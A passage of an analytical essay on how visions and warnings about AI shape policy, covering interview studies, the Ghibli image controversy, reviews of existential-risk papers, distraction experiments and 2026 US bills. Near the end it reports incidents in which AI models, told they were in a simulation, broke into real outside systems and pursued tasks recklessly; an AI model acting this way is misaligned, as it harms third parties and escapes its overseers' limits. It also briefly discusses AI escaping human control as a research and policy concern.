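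Chinese interviewees gave less weight to the tool view. Many saw AI as a trustworthy solution to problems such as inequality, crime and an ageing population. They mentioned lending systems that could help poorer people get credit, and facial recognition that they believed had reduced crime. Here, people in universities as well as companies promoted AI as a technical fix.

#### Modest in the office, grand in public

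Several people in the American technology industry described a gap between how their companies talk in public and how staff talk at work. "Publicly, we're saying AI," one said, but at work colleagues discussed specific types of model functions. Another acknowledged that the label helps with marketing. Some of this gap is harmless, since specialists in any field use more precise terms with each other than with outsiders.

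Richter found a sharper contrast between two employees of one company. The first, who wrote the company's speeches, gave a polished interview about "this vision of AI everywhere". The second met Richter outside the city to stay anonymous. She called the industry's vocabulary "a running joke" among critics inside and outside it, and said that words such as "trustworthy", "responsible" and "fair" make money-making products sound nobler. Her account supports the idea that companies choose these words strategically, but it does not show that the work behind them is empty. Other interviewees, however, also said that company ethics departments had little power.

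One reason for companies to welcome regulation, according to a German interviewee, is that the larger ones "have the money to say yes". Rules that cost a lot to follow can protect a big company from smaller competitors. This would explain why a company might support both "Responsible AI" and a law on it without having changed its views.

#### Who depends on whom

The groups in this debate are not fully independent of one another. American universities and NGOs take money from technology companies, and people often move between all three. In Germany, companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen run AI laboratories whose members often hold university posts. Some German researchers turn down projects for ethical reasons, especially in weapons development. An academic who criticizes industry visions of AI may therefore depend on industry for funding or a future job, though the interviews do not show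 how often this changes what critics say.

In the conclusion to her thesis, Richter takes a milder view of corporate power than Mager and Katzenbach did, writing that "no individual stakeholder group entirely dominates the debate". But she also stresses that companies such as Meta have several roles at once. They develop AI, lobby on its regulation, fund research, and own the platforms where others debate it.

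The interviews provide limited evidence about governments. The study lists government among the sectors it covers, but its breakdown of interviewees includes only industry, academia, media and NGOs. Its account of officials' visions therefore seems to come largely from people who deal with them. One American interviewee said that policymakers respond to the language of economics and mostly do not understand the language of technology. That would help explain why the narrative of an AI race appeals to them, but an official might explain it differently.

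The gap is wider in China, where the researchers interviewed seven academics and three people from industry, but nobody from the government, the media or an NGO. Few independent groups there work on AI, and journalists agreed to informal consultations but declined interviews. The Chinese interviews therefore leave out the groups most likely to be critical, as well as the government, which Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng describe as the dominant force in AI there.

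### The Studio Ghibli images

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Katzenbach discussed the resulting controversy in a keynote on 15 June 2026 at a Barcelona festival of AI-generated film. According to ZeMKI's *Christian Katzenbach at RAIN Film Festival in Barcelona* (2026), he said platforms contradict themselves by publicly saying they support artists while encouraging people to imitate popular styles and quietly shifting the responsibility onto users.

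Copyright law protects particular films and drawings much more clearly than it protects a style, which leaves companies to decide what their products will imitate. OpenAI's generator refused requests for the style of an individual living artist but allowed the style of a whole studio. No parliament had voted on that distinction, and it was awkward in the case of Studio Ghibli, because many people identify the studio's style with its living co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki. Users learned the rule by trying out prompts. Lawmakers who want to change it later will have to deal with people and businesses that have grown used to it.

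Critics of AI-generated art also had some effect on the product. OpenAI said it had started refusing requests to imitate living artists in response to concerns in the creative community. This comes closer than national strategies or tweets to evidence that public argument changes what an AI system does. But the change was limited because the company only blocked the requests, and the underlying model could still imitate these artists.

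## Whether warnings about catastrophic AI work the same way

Much of the talk about AI since 2023 has been frightening. Prominent researchers and company leaders have warned of existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If hopeful visions of AI help bring it about, fearful ones might also shape policy, perhaps in the opposite direction.

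Katzenbach does not appear to have made a public statement on existential risk. The closest he came was in the 2021 study of national AI strategies, where he and Bareis argued that fear makes unpopular decisions easier to justify. They wrote that a bleak forecast casts national leaders as "saviors" who can step in or at least soften the worst outcome. Their examples of a "doomsday scenario" were AI destroying billions of jobs and AI provoking an international arms race. They did not mention extinction or name any unpopular decision that a government had pushed through in this way.

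According to the University of Bremen, Katzenbach took part in a radio podcast in October 2023 on whether fake images and audio threatened an "Infokalypse", but that is a worry about misinformation, not catastrophic AI. A post on the blog of HIIG, the Berlin institute where Katzenbach ran the AI project, is closer to the subject. In *Forget the "killing machine"*, Kettemann and Efferenn (2026) objected to a magazine cover story that compared AI to the atomic bomb, and they called AI a question of responsibility. Katzenbach has made similar points about responsibility, but the post is not a statement of his views.

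The 2021 argument would also need changes to apply to warnings of extinction. One fear in the strategies was having too little AI. The Pentagon warned that failing to adopt it would weaken America's alliances and reduce its prosperity. Such a warning is an argument for more AI, as a hopeful vision is, whereas people who warn of extinction usually want companies to slow down or stop.

### What papers on AI catastrophe take for granted

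Jascha Bareis has since extended the argument to existential risk, without Katzenbach. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the assumptions in academic papers on the subject. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 records. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject left 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

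Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by games and tests. A considerable share expect AI to become conscious or self-aware, often without explaining how. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The researchers are right to call this speculative, but an AI system would not need to be conscious to escape human control. The philosopher Leonard Dung's argument, in another paper from their sample, requires only that AI surpass people in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking, so doubts about machine consciousness do not affect it.

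Many papers also attach dates or probabilities to catastrophe. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make authors look like experts who can calculate the future, and imply that people must act. But a precise figure can lend unearned authority to reassuring claims as well as to warnings. One of Bareis and colleagues' own examples is Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's suggestion that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent.

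The papers most resemble the national strategies in the 2021 study in making AI seem to advance by itself, because almost none discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which it depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are better described as "wishful worries" (problems that would be nice to have compared with present ones) than as plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. But a paper that leaves out chip supplies may still be right about the danger, since a shortage of chips could delay dangerous AI without preventing it.

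The choice of papers also limits the conclusion. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they excluded them because they expected peer-reviewed work to be argued more carefully. The best arguments for existential risk may therefore not have the same weaknesses as the 81 papers.

### Has talk of extinction created lock-in?

Bareis and colleagues also claim that the catastrophic narrative is already "creating political lock-in effects". Their account starts in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it (Fortune, 2023), as did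 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The warning reached governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in September 2023. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject also came up in the White House and Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. A year later Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These examples show attention and access rather than lock-in, because a politician can easily drop a phrase from a speech and a working group is temporary.

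California's bill SB 1047 is a better example of a warning turning into policy. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 (the review gives August). California later kept the idea but chose a milder version, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

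One of the review's examples is wrong. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential risk agenda "into the center of US policymaking". Andreessen is one of that agenda's best-known opponents. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argues for faster technological development and treats talk of existential risk as harmful. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Bareis and colleagues may have grouped these men with the people who warn of extinction because both camps expect AI to become enormously powerful. But the two camps want opposite policies, and the one that wants fewer rules gained influence in Washington in 2025.

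Other governments also backed away from such warnings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, however. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation itself critical of existential risk talk, described a backlash in which France invited governments to an AI "Action" summit instead of a "Safety" one.

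Britain's AI Safety Institute may be the best evidence for lock-in. The government set it up in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, but its staff still study whether advanced models could deceive people or escape control. Like the German professorships and American research programmes, it is a funded organisation that has outlasted the political language that helped create it.

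### How risk stories might narrow policy

A warning could influence governments without creating lock-in by making some policies seem pointless or unthinkable. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for this effect by comparing one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity unless governments create an "off switch" for its development. Andreessen expects abundance unless regulators interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on AI's present harms to marginalised groups, expects inequality to deepen unless those groups gain power over the technology.

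Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed except for their own remedy. They think this leaves governments to choose between central control, no regulation and the belief that reform is futile, when they could experiment and adjust. But that exception makes a large difference, because MIRI thinks governments can still stop superhuman AI, whereas the inevitability narrative leaves people nothing to do but adapt.

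Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic thinking in policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied special rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the assumption that more computing power means more danger. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance. By this standard, almost any preventive rule, such as a fire code, would count as deterministic. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know how the narratives reach policymakers, so their comparison shows that the stories and rules are similar, but not whether one influenced the other.

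They would prefer governments to run pilot schemes, record the harm that AI causes and revise the rules as they learn. To the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends human control, they answer that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They leave open whether AI resembles nuclear power in this respect, although the case for waiting to learn from incidents depends on it.

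### Warnings that defeat themselves

A warning can look false because it succeeded. If a flood forecast persuades a town to build a dyke, the town stays dry because people believed the forecast. Warnings of extinction usually have this form. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, said in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the end of humanity is more likely than not "on the current trajectory", and the purpose of saying so is to change that trajectory.

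Performativity is therefore the wrong word for what a successful warning does. The newer definition of a sociotechnical imaginary fits better because it includes futures that people want to prevent. Katzenbach's broader claim, that talk about AI affects what governments do, can still be true. But the particular loop in which a vision attracts the money that makes it come true does not apply to a successful warning.

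Some warnings help bring about what they describe. The arms race, one of the two doomsday scenarios in the 2021 study, could easily be self-fulfilling, because a government that fears a rival's AI weapons may build its own, and the rival may respond in kind. A forecast of mass unemployment, the other scenario, might make job losses more or less likely. A government could respond by retraining workers, while employers could take the forecast as a reason to automate.

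Warnings of extinction could also backfire by advertising AI's power. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that uncertainty about humanity's survival is one of several that keep money and attention flowing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Investors who back AI safety can present themselves as guardians of humanity's future. This is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and based on public statements, and it does not trace any investment to a warning.

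### The charge of distraction

Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The journal *Nature* made this criticism in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bareis and colleagues agree, arguing that attention is limited, so giving more to one possible future leaves less for other things.

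Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

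In the first and third experiments, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people still thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction from those harms. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

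Hoes did not seem to want to defend warnings of extinction, since she called the scenarios "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. But in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines, and that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions could still be distracted even if readers are not, because a ministry has a fixed budget and a parliament has limited time. But attention to one danger can also help with another. An office that inspects AI models for dangerous capabilities could also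 check them for bias, and a government hostile to regulation may cut both kinds of work.

Campaigners have struggled to mobilise people around extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages centred on it have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If this is right, critics may overestimate how much public attention warnings of extinction can draw away from other issues.

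### Real progress and critics' hype

A prediction can be both politically useful and true, and Katzenbach's argument is consistent with this. But Bareis and Katzenbach did not always separate a prediction's usefulness from its truth in their 2021 study. They wrote that recent advances were "severely hyped", and gave the "apparently always imminent" arrival of general AI as an example of a myth.

AI has since done much that people would have dismissed as hype in 2021. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. AI also does a growing share of AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents had completed 46 per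 cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. These results give governments a reason to pay attention to AI that doesn't depend on rhetoric, though neither shows that AI will escape human control.

Progress in AI explains the amount of attention better than it explains the policies that follow. The US government required safety reports in October 2023 and dropped the requirement in January 2025, even though AI systems had become more capable. Leaders who knew about much the same technology drew opposite conclusions, so political beliefs and stories may also have influenced the policies.

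People who criticise technology can exaggerate its power as well. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into fears. Vice discussed the term in relation to predictions that AI will destroy humanity. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied it to the 2023 letter calling for a pause, arguing that the media had spread the letter's dramatic claims uncritically. The essay also dismissed ChatGPT as "a text generator" and denied that such software was a step towards general intelligence. That judgement looks much weaker now that successors to those systems prove theorems, so critics can also underrate a technology.

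The idea of criti-hype can also apply to research on AI talk. Governments like to present their strategies as historic, and a researcher who says these strategies bring the future into being may be accepting the governments' view of their own importance.

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue that calling a tool "hype" means saying it cannot do what its sellers promise, which misses what people use it for. They point to the US State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it can revoke over what they have said. Such a programme can work despite its mistakes if one aim is to frighten people into silence, since everyone then fears being next. Employers can likewise use the threat of replacement to hold down wages, even if the software does the job less well than a person.

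These examples support Katzenbach's view that a claim about AI can have effects whether or not it is true. Blix and Glimmer, however, think that ending the hype would solve hardly any problems, because employers and governments would still want cheaper labour and more control. On that view, talk about AI may be more a tool of people who already have power than a force that shapes events itself.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

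In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk. AInauten News' *Will it kill off humanity?* (2026) reported that insiders' warnings were increasing pressure to curb superintelligence.

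By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before companies release advanced models. Another proposal, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

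Katzenbach's argument helps explain parts of this. An alarming forecast created a demand for someone to take charge, and politicians offered to do so, as one would expect from the 2021 study. If one of the proposals passes, the new regulator will have staff and a budget and will be more lasting than a speech. But its job would be to prevent the future described in the warning. Criti-hype also doesn't explain Coxon's resignation well, since someone who quits a company and accuses it of acting irresponsibly is unlikely to be advertising it.

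The argument leaves out what the AI systems had done. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they gave legislators more concrete grounds for concern than a forecast.

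Elections mattered too. Before the November midterms, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Politicians were still discussing these nearer problems despite concern about extinction, and legislators may have had them in mind when they backed stronger rules. In early December none of the three proposals was law, and each would still need President Trump's signature.
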